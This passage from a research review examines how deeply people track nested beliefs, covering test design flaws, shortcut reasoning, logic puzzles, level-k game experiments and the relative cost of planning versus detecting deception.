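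People's scores were related to their social lives. Van Duijn's review lists studies in which people with higher scores had a larger "support clique", the innermost circle of people they rely on for emotional support, and more grey matter in the orbital prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in social behaviour. Teachers rated children with higher scores as more socially competent. People with lower scores were more inclined to blame others when something went wrong. Dunbar and other theorists used this apparent ability to keep track of nested thoughts to explain how people understand one another in conversation, maintain large social networks, and came to have religion and fiction.

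These correlations suggest that the task measures something useful, though not necessarily depth. Hirashima and Igarashi (2022), in *Is Mentalizing Essential to Predict Human Network Size?*, point out that reading the minds of all 150 or so people in an active network would be very inefficient, and they see no rigorous evidence that the networks depend directly on this ability. Van Duijn suggests that the test itself may be a social situation. Someone faced with a confusing question has to guess what the experimenter meant, and people who are good at that may also be good at getting on with others.

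### Right answers from part of the chain

In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) found that 7 of the 50 questions about mental states in the Imposing Memory Task could not be answered from the story. For example, the answer key marks as false a statement that depends on whether Henry wanted to play a trick, which the story never reveals. Another 13 questions split the chain of nested mental states into separate pieces. One statement, supposedly of depth four, was that Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward, that Edward wanted to marry Susan, and that Jim would have liked to marry Susan. Each piece has depth two, and a participant could check them one at a time.

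Van Duijn found a subtler problem with the statement about Pete. Pete was talking to Sam, and people who tell someone what they think normally want that person to know it. The two outer layers therefore add nothing to work out. The remaining question is whether Pete believed that Henry meant to mislead Sam, which has depth three.

Other faults made the test harder. The instructions were to answer "false" if the story gave no evidence for a statement. In one unpublished study, 8 of 25 people said it was false that Henry knew Sam believed Henry knew where the post office was. The statement is marked "true" in the answer key, but nothing in the story shows Henry thinking about what Sam believed, so these participants may have been following the instructions.

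O'Grady and colleagues expected a better test to reveal greater ability. They wrote four stories whose plots nested thoughts seven levels deep and filmed two versions of each, one acted out and one told by a narrator. After each story, 66 Edinburgh students watched pairs of short clips and chose the clip in each pair that fitted the story. They were right about 90% of the time, with no measurable decline up to level seven, although they became less confident as the levels increased. O'Grady and colleagues compared the ability to vision, which people use without effort even though it is complicated to describe.

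Their questions also allowed shortcuts. In one story, Megan has learned about several unreturned crushes and is deciding whether to tell her friend Lauren. For the question with the most nested thoughts, one clip showed Megan planning to tell Lauren and the other showed her deciding not to. The acted story ended with Megan saying she would tell Lauren everything that night. Van Duijn points out that a viewer who remembered this last line could choose the right clip without thinking about the other nested thoughts.

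Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in writing with 117 students. About half chose between two continuations, as before, and the others saw only one and judged whether it fitted the story. Accuracy was 85% with two continuations and 81% with one. It declined with depth but stayed above chance at every depth up to seven in both groups. The high scores are therefore robust and don't depend on comparing two answers. But people who see only one continuation can still judge it without following the whole chain. If it says that Stephen doesn't know that Elaine knows how Bernard feels, someone can reject it by remembering only that Stephen knew all about the affair.

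Wilson and colleagues use the term "partial-chain reasoning" for answering a deeply nested question by following only some of its layers. They illustrate it with a question of depth nine from Oesch and Dunbar's study. Frank shares a house with Betty and Brian, who send him shopping. Brian tells him what they need and leaves for work. Betty then reminds Frank that she wants only free-range or organic food, and he becomes confused. The statement to judge, which is false, begins "Frank realised that Betty wanted Brian to think" and continues through six more mental states before it reaches the shopping.

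A participant who gives up partway might consider only the first few layers of the statement, or only the last few. For example, someone who considers only the last three layers will ask whether Brian knew that Frank was confused about what Betty wanted. Brian had already left, so the answer is "false", which is also the right answer for the full statement. There are eight ways to shorten the statement from each end, and Wilson and colleagues calculate that 14 of the 16 shortened versions give the right answer.

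One of the 14 is doubtful. Wilson and colleagues mark it as false that Frank realised what Betty wanted and that he was confused about it. Betty told him what she wanted and he became confused, so one of these should be true. Without this one, 13 of the 16 shortened versions still lead to the right answer. Wilson and colleagues found similar problems in more than half of the questions that Oesch and Dunbar and O'Grady and colleagues had used.

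### The picture in the garden

To catch people who stop partway, Wilson and colleagues wrote stories in which most of the shortened questions have different answers from the full one. In one, Peter is in the garden with his sister Mary, Mum, Dad and Gran. He leaves his drawing in a box there and goes to the toilet. Mary hides the drawing behind a bush as a trick while the adults watch. The adults see the wind blow it under the car, but Mary doesn't. Mum goes indoors to answer the door. Dad tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, and Gran goes with her. On the way, Gran suggests the study instead. Mary meets Peter, and together they leave the drawing on a shelf in the living room. After Mary has gone, Peter hides it in his bedroom.

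The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the picture is. The table shows the answers to the full question and to six shortened versions of it.

| Layers followed | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gran thinks | study | Gran suggested it |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | kitchen | Dad doesn't know that the plan changed |
| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | under the car | Mum left before Dad mentioned the kitchen |
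| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | behind the bush | Mary doesn't know that Mum saw the wind move it |
| **Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks** | **little box** | **Peter missed the trick** |
| Peter thinks | bedroom | Peter hid it there |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | living room | They left it there together |

The other two shortened versions, which start with Peter and stop at Mum or Dad, also give the answer "little box", so the new test can still slightly overestimate how many nested thoughts people can keep track of.

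In the first experiment, Wilson and colleagues analysed answers from 66 people, who each read two of Oesch and Dunbar's stories, then the garden story and a second new story about trainee chefs and a stolen prawn cocktail. Each story had one question of depth five with seven possible answers, and the story stayed on the screen while people answered. Participants got 80% right on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, where guessing would give 14%. In one of the old stories, every shortened version of the question led to the right answer. Offering $4 for a perfect score made no clear difference.

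Removing the shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. The new stories had five characters where the old ones had four, the chef story was much longer than the others, and everyone read the new stories last. The order can't have mattered much, because 30 people in a second experiment read only the new stories and did just as badly, with 15% correct.

Wilson and colleagues gave another 30 people in that experiment a lot of help. They offered them £10 for a perfect score, told them to take as much time as they needed, and suggested using pen and paper. They also built up to the hardest question one layer at a time, asking first where Gran thought the picture was, then where Dad thought Gran thought it was, and so on. This group answered 45% of the depth-five questions correctly. The help made more difference in the garden story, where 19 of the 30 succeeded, than in the chef story, where 8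 did. Because everyone in the group got all of this help, we can't tell which parts of it mattered.

Even with this help, most people answered correctly in both stories only at depths one and two. Some adults failed at depth two, which many five- and six-year-olds manage in simpler stories. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the number of characters, places and events that the new stories needed. If so, people score low at depth five partly because the story is hard to keep track of, and they might do better with a simpler plot.

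The wrong answers could have shown how much partial-chain reasoning contributed, since each one corresponds to stopping at a particular point in the chain. For example, a participant who followed only the last two layers would choose the kitchen. But Wilson and colleagues report only how many answers were right.

The new questions also have a shortcut that Wilson and colleagues do not discuss. People can answer any of them by finding the last place that all the characters named in the question knew about together. All five characters were in the garden when the picture was in the box, so the box is the answer when the question names all five. The answer is behind the bush if the question leaves out Peter, and under the car if it leaves out both Peter and Mary. This rule gives the right answer at every depth in both stories, and it requires keeping track of who witnessed what but very little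 nesting. Some of the 45% may therefore have answered correctly without holding five nested thoughts in mind.

People may also use a rule like this outside the laboratory. Van Duijn argues that in conversation we mostly rely on what everyone present knows, and start working out individual perspectives when we notice that someone's differs. For most purposes this works as well as following the whole chain and takes much less effort.

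### Do the possibilities have to be counted?

Wilson and colleagues also argue that deep nesting should be difficult because the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly. If *A* is the number of people, *L* the number of places where the object might be, and *R* the depth, they give the number of possibilities as

*AL*(*AL* − *L*)<sup>*R* − 1</sup>.

With two people and two boxes, there are 4 × 2<sup>*R* − 1</sup> possibilities at depth *R*, or 4 at depth one and 64 at depth five. Each possibility specifies a belief at every layer. At depth three, for example, Ann might think the coin is in the red box, think Ben thinks it is in the blue box, and think Ben thinks she thinks it is in the red box. At depth five, the chain can start with either person and each of the five layers can contain either box, which gives 2 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 64 possibilities.

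The growth comes from recording what is believed at every layer. A single statement, such as "Ann thinks Ben thinks Ann thinks it is in the red box", names only one box. If two people alternate, there are just four such statements at each depth, because the only choices are who comes first and which of the two boxes comes last.

If the shopping is simplified to two possible beliefs, the formula gives 6 × 4<sup>8</sup> = 393,216 possibilities at depth nine for the three housemates. This figure is for depth nine alone, although Wilson and colleagues present it as the total for all depths up to nine. For the garden story, which has five people and seven places, the formula gives about 21.5 million possibilities at depth five.

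People can find the picture without searching through 21.5 million possibilities. The question names the five people in order, which leaves 7<sup>5</sup> = 16,807 ways of assigning places to the layers, and the events of the story then determine the place at each layer. A reader who starts with Gran and works outwards solves five problems, each with seven possible answers. The formula therefore counts the situations that could arise, not the steps needed to understand the one that did. Wilson and colleagues accept that earlier researchers may never have meant that people consider every possibility.

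A player in the game with the coin and two boxes doesn't need to consider all 64 either, since each level responds to only one thought. A player who doesn't know how far the opponent has reasoned has more to consider, but could compare a few likely levels and ignore the rest.

### Dropping the outer layer

People's mistakes can show the depth at which they stop reasoning. In *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles*, Minculescu, Top and colleagues (2025) used variations of a puzzle called "Cheryl's Birthday". Cheryl gives her friends Albert and Bernard a list of ten dates, one of which is her birthday. She tells only Albert the month and only Bernard the day. In the depth-two version, the list is May 17 and 18, June 14, July 16 and 18, August 15, 16 and 17, and September 14 and 15. Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday. Bernard replies that he didn't know at first, but now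 does.

June appears only once on the list, so if Cheryl had told Albert "June", he would have known the date. His remark therefore rules out June 14. Bernard now knows the answer, so his day must appear only once among the remaining dates. The only such day is the 14th, so the birthday is September 14.

The researchers changed the dates and the conversation to vary the depth from one to four. Forty-two students in Groningen finished all eight puzzles, two at each depth, with pen and paper to help them. They solved 82% at depth one, 51% at depth two, 35% at depth three and 2% at depth four. The puzzles had twelve possible answers, so random guessing would have solved 8%. The students did worse than that at depth four, with two right answers out of 84, which suggests they were mostly following some line of reasoning that led them to the wrong answer.

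In *Cutting Cheryl's Birthday cake*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Minculescu (2024) proposes that when people meet a statement nested too deeply for them, they drop layers until they can handle what is left. In the puzzle with depth three, Albert says, "I know that you don't know when Cheryl's birthday is." Two dates on the list, May 18 and June 17, have a day that appears in no other date. Albert can be certain that Bernard doesn't know the birthday only if the month isn't May or June, so his statement rules out every date in those months.

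A solver who reduces "I know that you don't know" to "you don't know" rules out May 18 and June 17 but keeps May 15 and June 15. The right answer is September 15, which Bernard could identify only if no other 15th remained. With the two extra dates still on the list, none of the remaining days is unique, so the puzzle seems to have no solution.

Minculescu and colleagues tested versions of this model against the students' answers. A version that cut every statement down to depth two explained patterns that neither perfect reasoning nor informed guessing could. Dropping layers from the front of a statement, as in the example, fit the answers better than dropping them from the back. The model describes people's answers, which they may have reached without literally deleting part of a sentence. The deeper puzzles also had more complicated conversations and took more steps to solve, which Minculescu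 and colleagues acknowledge could account for some of the decline.

Dropping the first level of a nested thought removes the outermost thinker. The five- and six-year-olds tested with the chocolate story mostly made this mistake. They left out Ayla and said what Murat thought.

A mistake of this kind would help a deceiver. If Ben drops the outer layer from "Ann thinks I think she uses red", he is left with "I think she uses red" and opens the red box. A detective who loses the first part of "the thief wants me to think it was B" is left thinking it was B, as the thief intended. However, everyone in the birthday puzzles tells the truth, and participants know this. People might be less likely to drop the outer layer when they have a reason to be suspicious.

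Limited working memory could explain why people drop layers. Minculescu and colleagues discuss an account in which people process nested beliefs one at a time, holding each result while they work out the next. When there are too many to hold, some go into long-term memory, where retrieval is slow and unreliable. In *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015) tested 110 adolescents and young adults on the Imposing Memory Task and on a false-belief task with up to three levels. Participants did worse at levels three to five than at levels one and two, and those with better working memory had higher total scores.

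That correlation is hard to interpret, because a good memory also helps people remember the story. The later experiments are more informative, because forgetting the facts can't have been the main problem in them. People did badly on the garden story even though it stayed on the screen, and on the birthday puzzles even though they could write things down. The main problem could have been holding and combining intermediate results, since people have to work out a belief before they can write it down.

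Valle and colleagues also found that age made a difference in the false-belief task, where participants had to predict what a character would do, but not in the Imposing Memory Task, where they only had to recognise what a character thought. People may therefore keep getting better at using nested beliefs after they have stopped getting better at recognising them. The receivers in the two-table game had a similar difficulty at depth one, since they could guess what the sender expected but failed to use that guess.

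### How a story helps its readers

People can enjoy plots full of schemes and misunderstandings even if they struggle beyond depth two. Van Duijn argues that this is because the narrative spares readers from having to hold the whole chain in mind. Storytellers introduce characters' thoughts over many sentences, attach them to events, and use words such as "prankster" or "mislead" to convey a whole scheme. The test questions put the whole chain into one sentence of a kind that people hardly ever use. In a collection of ten million words of spoken Dutch, van Duijn found no sentence with four or more nested clauses about mental states.

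Some failures at depth five could therefore be failures to understand the question. This applies to Wilson and colleagues' questions as well as the older ones, since nobody would normally ask where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks a picture is. The acted clips that O'Grady and colleagues used were much closer to ordinary life, but that also gave viewers plenty of ways to avoid tracking the nested thoughts. It is hard to write a test that sounds natural and also requires people to follow every layer.

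Literary critics can also overstate how many layers of thought readers must track to follow a book. Van Duijn discusses the critic Lisa Zunshine, who starts her count for a passage of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with what Woolf intends her readers to believe. This adds two layers, Woolf's intention and her readers' belief, to the characters' own thoughts. Readers can follow the passage without considering Woolf's intentions.

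Shakespeare's *Othello* shows how a playwright can make a deception easy to follow. Iago wants Othello to think that Desdemona loves Cassio, which has depth three. Before Iago leaves Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's lodgings, he tells the audience his plan. When Othello later sees Cassio with the handkerchief, the audience already knows what Iago wants him to conclude, and only has to notice that he does. Wilson and colleagues suggest that skilled plotting, much like their own build-up of questions, lets people work out the earlier layers before they meet the next one, but they did not test this with plays or novels.

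The targets of real deceptions don't get this kind of help. Othello sees the same handkerchief as the audience, but only the audience has been told that Iago planted it.

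## Do people stop after one or two steps because they cannot go on or because they need not?

People who reason only one or two steps ahead in a game may be unable to go further, or may expect that nobody else will. Both explanations are partly right. A sizeable minority of players fail at the first step, even in games where their expectations of other players make no difference. Many of those who get past it can go further, and do so when their opponents seem cleverer, but they usually gain little from it, and in some games they do worse by thinking one step too far.

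### Two thirds of the average

The game of guessing two thirds of the average is a convenient test because each step of reasoning leads to a different number. In the level-k model, guesses start at 50 and fall to 33, 22, 15 and 10. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, since otherwise whoever chose the highest number would do better with a lower one.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game in a classroom with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 marks, then about 13 dollars, for the winner of each round. In the four sessions where the target was two thirds of the average, the 67 players guessed 36.73 on average in the first round, and nobody chose 0. One in ten chose a number above 67, which is never a better choice than 67. Almost half of the guesses were between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, close to what one or two steps would give. At most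 a tenth of the players went further than two steps.

The average was 36.73, so the target was about 24.5. The table shows how far a player would have been from the target after each number of steps.

| Steps | Guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24.5 |

A player who took three steps would have missed by slightly more than a player who took one, and a player who worked out the equilibrium would have done almost as badly as one who didn't think at all. The averages differed between the four sessions, but two steps gave the closest guess in each. So Nagel's players had little reason to take more than two steps, whether or not they could have.

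Each group played three more rounds, and the average guess fell, in one session from 36 to 9. Guesses can fall this way without deeper thought if players start from the last round's average and take the same two steps again. When Nagel measured guesses from that starting point, two steps remained the most common depth in every round, although the share of players at three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth. She found that about 73% of the adjustments followed a simpler rule, which doesn't require thinking about what other people think. Players who had guessed too high a fraction of the previous round's average chose a lower fraction the next time, and players who had guessed too low a fraction chose a higher one.

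### Who takes more steps?

Camerer and colleagues fitted their cognitive hierarchy model to 24 sets of guesses and estimated the average number of steps that players took in each. The estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Since other kinds of games gave similar results, the researchers recommend 1.5 as a general-purpose figure. These are steps of best response, so even a player who takes two needs a nested thought of depth one at most. Most adults manage a depth of about two in an unfamiliar story, which suggests that many players stop before they reach their limit.

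The estimates varied a great deal between groups. All of those in the table were guessing two thirds of the average.

| Players | Number of people | Average guess | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
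| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

The differences in the last column may reflect people's own ability or what they expect of the other players. Camerer and colleagues suggest that skill and training make thinking easier, but people in these experiments usually play against others like themselves, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A Caltech student may guess 23 because Caltech students are good at mathematics, or because the student expects the other players, who are also from Caltech, to reason well.

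The game theorists are the most informative group, because they know the whole chain of reasoning and where it ends. Their most common guess was 0, but their average was 19, so many must have chosen a number well above 0. They presumably did so because they doubted that everyone else would choose 0, and they were right. Two thirds of their average was about 13, which is closer to 19 than to 0.

Some evidence points to limited ability. Camerer and colleagues cite a study by Devetag and Warglien in which people who could remember longer strings of digits were somewhat better at ruling out bad strategies step by step. They also report unpublished estimates of less than one step of reasoning in signalling games, where a player has to infer something from another player's choice of signal. They attribute this to the extra load on working memory. If so, receivers of possibly deceptive messages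 may reason less deeply than players in the guessing game, even if both groups have the same opinion of their opponents.

### When a low opinion of others is no excuse

One way to separate the two explanations is to use a game in which a player should make the same choice whatever the opponent does. The guessing game with only two players is such a game. Suppose the lower number is *a* and the higher is *b*. Two thirds of their average is (*a* + *b*)/3, which is closer to *a*. The lower number therefore wins, and a player who chooses 0 can't lose.

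Camerer and colleagues gave this version to 24 students at Pasadena City College, a community college, and 24 at Caltech. The Pasadena students guessed 54.2 on average, about what random picks would have given. The Caltech students averaged 21.7, and their most common choice was 0. Anyone who takes even one step will choose 0, so if 1.5 steps were the right figure here, about 78% of people should have chosen it, but far fewer did.

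The Pasadena students can't have been making allowances for naive opponents, since 0 is the best choice against a naive opponent too. They hadn't worked out how to win the game, which takes arithmetic and some care but no thinking about another mind. Their result is evidence of limited ability or effort, but it doesn't show how many thoughts they could nest.

A betting game comes closer to testing how people reason about another player. Camerer and colleagues describe Sovik's 2000 replication of an experiment by Sonsino, Erev and Gilat. Each of four states, A to D, is equally likely to be the true one, and each player gets partial information about which it is. Both then decide whether to bet, and one pays the other only if both accept. In the table, the players are Ann and Ben, and the amounts are what Ann would win from Ben or lose to him.

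| | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's gain if both bet | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |
| What Ann knows | A or B | A or B | C or D | C or D |
| What Ben knows | A | B or C | B or C | D |
| Players in Ann's role who bet | 77% | 77% | 53% | 53% |
| Players in Ben's role who bet | 0% | 83% | 83% | 100% |

Suppose Ann knows that the state is A or B, and a bet would win her 32 points in A and lose her 28 in B. If the state is A, Ben knows it and will refuse, so she can only lose by accepting. The bet looks good if she overlooks this and treats her chances of winning and losing as even. Given how often players in Ben's role bet, accepting lost a player in Ann's position an average of 11.6 points, yet 77% accepted.

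Expecting Ben to play badly doesn't justify this choice. The bet would break even only if about 73% of the players in Ben's role accepted a sure loss of 32. None did in Sovik's experiment, and only about 20% did in the original. The players in Ann's role probably never asked what Ben would do if he knew the state was A. That required only one step of reasoning about what he would know, which is well within what adults manage in stories.

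In strict game theory, if Ann refuses when she knows the state is A or B, Ben should refuse when he knows it is B or C, because he can then win nothing in B and may lose in C. Yet 83% of the players in Ben's role accepted, and they were right to. So many players in Ann's role bet when they shouldn't have that accepting was worth about 5.5 points on average. We can't tell whether the players in Ben's role foresaw this mistake or simply didn't think about Ann, but either way they didn't need the next step of reasoning to do well.

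### A simpler contest

Whether people take that first step depends partly on how the game is set up. Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang (2002), whose work Camerer and colleagues cite as further evidence of limited thinking, used a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or move to the next cell in a row. Each cell has a payoff for each player. Suppose Ann moves first and the payoffs are as follows.

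| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben's payoff | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Who decides whether to stop | Ann | Ben | Ann | game ends |

If Ben looks only one cell ahead, he will move from cell 2 to cell 3 to get 3 instead of 2. Ann would then move on to cell 4 and end up with 2, so she should stop at once and keep her 3. But if Ben realises that Ann will move on from cell 3, he will expect to get only 1 by moving and will stop at cell 2. Ann should then move, because she will get 4. So her best choice depends on whether she thinks Ben will consider her next move.

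Hedden and Zhang found that people mostly began by expecting an opponent who looked only one cell ahead. Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012) found deeper reasoning in a simpler and more competitive game. Goodie, who led the study, said in a University of Georgia press release that people reason recursively "fairly easily and automatically" if the game is simple and draws their attention to competition.

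People reason more deeply when a game is made simpler and more competitive, so the shallower depth they reach in other games is not a fixed limit. But this improvement could mean either that they could not go further before or that they saw no need to. A simpler game leaves more working memory for the opponent's thoughts, and a more competitive one gives people a reason to expect the opponent to be thinking hard.

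### Cleverer opponents and bigger prizes

A more direct approach is to keep the game the same and change the opponent. Players who have reached their limit cannot reason more steps against a better opponent, so any who do must have stopped before their limit against the weaker one.

In *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012), students played the guessing game against other undergraduates, graduate students trained in game theory, or computers that chose at random. Students who expected to face the graduate students guessed lower. Those facing the random computers did not need to predict how deeply anyone would think, so players who guessed far from 33 in that condition had probably misunderstood the game.

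Alaoui and Penta (2016) varied both the opponent and the prize. Each of two players chose a whole number from 11 to 20 and received that many tokens. A player who chose exactly one less than the opponent received 20 more, and players who chose the same number each received 10 more. Someone who ignores the bonus should choose 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, so each lower number takes one more step of reasoning. Participants chose lower numbers when they believed the opponent was more sophisticated.

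They also chose lower numbers when the bonus rose from 20 to 80 tokens. Alaoui and Penta's theory is that people take another step only if it seems worth the mental effort. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, which builds on the theory, explains that the value of a step is essentially the most a player could gain by taking it. Changing the bonus is a useful test of the theory because it should have no effect in a standard level-k model, where the best response to 19 is 18 whether the bonus is 20 or 80.

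The effect of the bonus is not conclusive, though, because real players are unsure what the opponent will do. Suppose a player thinks there is a 35% chance that the opponent will choose 20, a 45% chance of 19 and a 20% chance of 18. With the small bonus, choosing 19 earns 30.5 tokens on average and choosing 18 earns 29. With the large bonus, 19 earns 51.5 and 18 earns 56. The player should therefore switch from 19 to 18 without thinking any harder or changing any belief. Experimenters who also ask players what they expect have found that, when stakes are higher, players respond better to their own stated beliefs and expect their opponents to be more sophisticated.

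Camerer and colleagues also found more steps of reasoning when more money was at stake. In a version of the guessing game with an equilibrium of 72, they estimated about 5 steps for players competing for 4 dollars a round and 2 to 2.5 for those competing for 1 dollar. The 4-dollar group had only 14 people. The estimates also exaggerate how deeply players reasoned, because each step in this version moves the guess only slightly.

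Two further observations suggest that 1.5 steps is not a ceiling. Players sometimes take more steps after an experimenter asks them what they think others will do. Camerer and colleagues also estimated that people playing a series of 22 games took about 0.7 more steps in the second half than in the first, although nobody told them how they were doing. The games differed, so the later ones may simply have been easier.

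If each person had a fixed depth of reasoning, people who reasoned deeply in one game should also do so in others. Georganas, Healy and Weber, in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found that this held in one family of similar games. In another family, players' levels of reasoning were virtually uncorrelated from game to game, and even their ranking changed. Direct measures of strategic intelligence were generally unrelated to players' levels in either family. This counts against a single personal limit, although levels inferred from a few choices may be too noisy to reveal one.

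A player may be able to follow "she thinks that I think" but still not reason as game theory assumes, because they doubt that their opponent will act rationally. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) note that researchers usually blame such failures on limited ability. They avoid using intelligence tests to find out who has reached their limit, because the tests may measure something else.

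People seem to have reasonable ideas about how other players differ. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) asked one group of participants to predict how another group had played. The predictors often expected a few players to follow a naive strategy, others to respond to that strategy, and some to go further. Someone who expects this mix of players has good reason to stop after two steps.

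None of these experiments measures how much of the shallow play each cause explains, but the balance seems to change with depth. In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average of 1.5 steps, about 22% of players take no steps, probably in most cases because they haven't understood the game or haven't tried. Another 59% take one or two steps. Limited ability stops some of them, but the game theorists' guesses and the response to stronger opponents suggest that a large share stop because of what they expect of others and the effort of thinking. Ability becomes the main limit again at depths of three or four, which few players in these games reach. At those depths, most people failed the birthday puzzles even when everyone in the story told the truth.

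### What is another step worth?

In the cognitive hierarchy model, each extra step of thinking helps a player less than the one before. Players who think further predict everyone else more accurately, but their predictions soon change very little. If players take an average of 1.5 steps, those who take one to six steps guess 33.3, 26.7, 23.9, 22.8, 22.5 and 22.4. The second step changes the guess by almost seven, and the sixth by about a tenth.

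Camerer and colleagues also calculated what deep thinking would have earned in five sets of experiments, by comparing players' actual earnings with those of a hypothetical player who used the model to predict the others and responded as well as possible. This player would have earned between 7% and 9% more in four of the sets and 40% more in the fifth. The fifth set consisted of games such as matching pennies, the two-box game played with coins, where the equilibrium is to be unpredictable. Most of the lying games have the same structure, so extra depth may be worth more in deception than elsewhere. However, the 40% figure may be inflated because players in these games could lose money as well as win it, which kept average earnings down.

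The advantage depends on knowing how far the others have thought. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player who doesn't think about the opponent chooses rock. One step of reasoning then leads to paper, two to scissors and three back to rock. If the opponent takes one step and chooses paper, a player who takes two steps wins, but a player who takes three chooses rock and loses, as does a player who takes none. The senders in Sutter's experiment who told the truth because they expected disbelief made the same kind of mistake.

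Players who are unsure of the opponent's level can protect themselves by stopping early. Suppose a player thinks that 40% of opponents will choose rock and 60% paper. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so if a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, it earns 0.2 points on average. Paper takes fewer steps of reasoning and earns more, an average of 0.4 points, because it beats rock and draws with paper.

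Computer simulations also show that greater depth eventually helps less. De Weerd et al. (2013) simulated players with different orders of theory of mind competing in four games. Players with first-order and second-order theory of mind (depths one and two) clearly beat opponents with lower orders, but a third order brought only a small further advantage.

*Theory of mind in the Mod game* points out that second-order theory of mind greatly helps simulated players in repeated rock-paper-scissors, yet people's choices in games where both sides move at once suggest that they use less. One reason may be that the simulated players meet the same opponent many times and can learn how far that opponent thinks, while a person playing a game only once has to guess.

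But people may use methods other than simulating an opponent's reasoning, even when they could learn about that opponent. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* compared the choices of children and adults in repeated matching pennies with those of several kinds of simulated player. Many participants seemed to use theory of mind, but the analysis also often classified participants as simply reacting to the previous round. It makes little sense to ask why these reactive players stopped after one or two steps, because they may not have been reasoning about the opponent's mind at all.

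### The arms race between liars and their targets

If deeper thinking brings so little, it is unclear why people can nest thoughts at all. One proposal is that deception drove an arms race, in which liars and their targets each had to get better at predicting the other as the other improved. Ştefan Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) models this process in populations of simulated agents, treating deception as a pressure towards deeper theory of mind.

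The two-table game shows how such a race could start and why it might stop. Senders would begin to lie, so receivers would distrust them. Senders would then mislead by telling the truth, and receivers would go back to trusting them, which returns everyone to their original behavior. A sender who has reasoned through the whole cycle then does no better than one who has always told the truth, despite the extra effort.

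The race could also settle at the game's equilibrium, where every strategy earns the same. Nobody then gains by thinking further, and if thinking takes any effort, those who think less do better. A simple choice between truth and lies therefore rewards staying one step ahead of current opponents and noticing when they change, but it doesn't keep rewarding greater depth. Greater depth would keep helping only if each new step led to something that shallower players don't already do, as it might when a liar can plant evidence or build a reputation first.

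## Why would working back from a deception cost more than planning one?

A deceiver can stop at the first plan that works, but an investigator has to compare all the plans that could have left the same evidence. The investigator therefore has more to work out, even when the deceiver's reasoning is shallow. How much more depends largely on whether the investigator can solve one layer of the problem and reuse the answer, which is harder when people know different things. The investigator can also avoid most of the work by noticing that something is wrong, or by relying on one good clue, without reconstructing the deceiver's plan.

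### One route or every route

The thief in the snack study knows who took the snack but not where the crumbs will fall, and so has to consider how crumbs on each tile of a route would look to a naive detective. But the thief needs only one route that looks innocent enough, and may find it by comparing the direct route with a single detour.

The detective knows nothing about the walk except where the crumbs fell. To judge how likely A was to leave them there, the detective has to consider every route A might have taken, and then do the same for B. If the flatmates may be deceptive, the probability of each route also depends on what the thief expects a naive detective to conclude from it.

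Imagining a few routes helps the detective much less than it helps the thief. Suppose that 6% of A's likely routes and 4% of B's cross the tile with the crumbs. If the detective imagines ten routes for each flatmate, there is a 36% chance that none of the twenty crosses the tile and the detective learns nothing. A thief who imagines ten routes can take the best of them.

A thief planning a deception also has to reason like a detective, to predict a naive detective's verdict. We can compare planning a deception with working back from one by counting simulated routes. The model by Teo and colleagues samples 1,000 routes per suspect, so a naive detective with two suspects needs 2,000. The table shows the totals for a sophisticated suspect and a sophisticated detective. In the "stored" columns, they work out the naive detective's verdict for every tile once and then look it up. In the "repeated"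 columns, they simulate the naive detective again for every route a thief might take.

| Number of suspects | Thief, stored | Detective, stored | Thief, repeated | Detective, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 10 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 10 million | 100 million |

With two suspects, the detective does at most twice as much work as a thief who considers all 1,000 routes. Most of the detective's disadvantage would come from the thief being able to stop before considering them all. With ten suspects and no storage, the detective does ten times as much work, because the thief still has only one person's routes to plan.

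### What each extra layer costs

The repeated columns illustrate a general rule. If each simulated agent draws *n* samples of the agent inside it, *d* layers take about *n*<sup>*d*</sup> samples. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017), a mathematical paper about estimating one average inside another, shows that the innermost layer accounts for most of the computation. With ten samples per agent, three layers take 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 simulations, and 90% of them are in the innermost layer.

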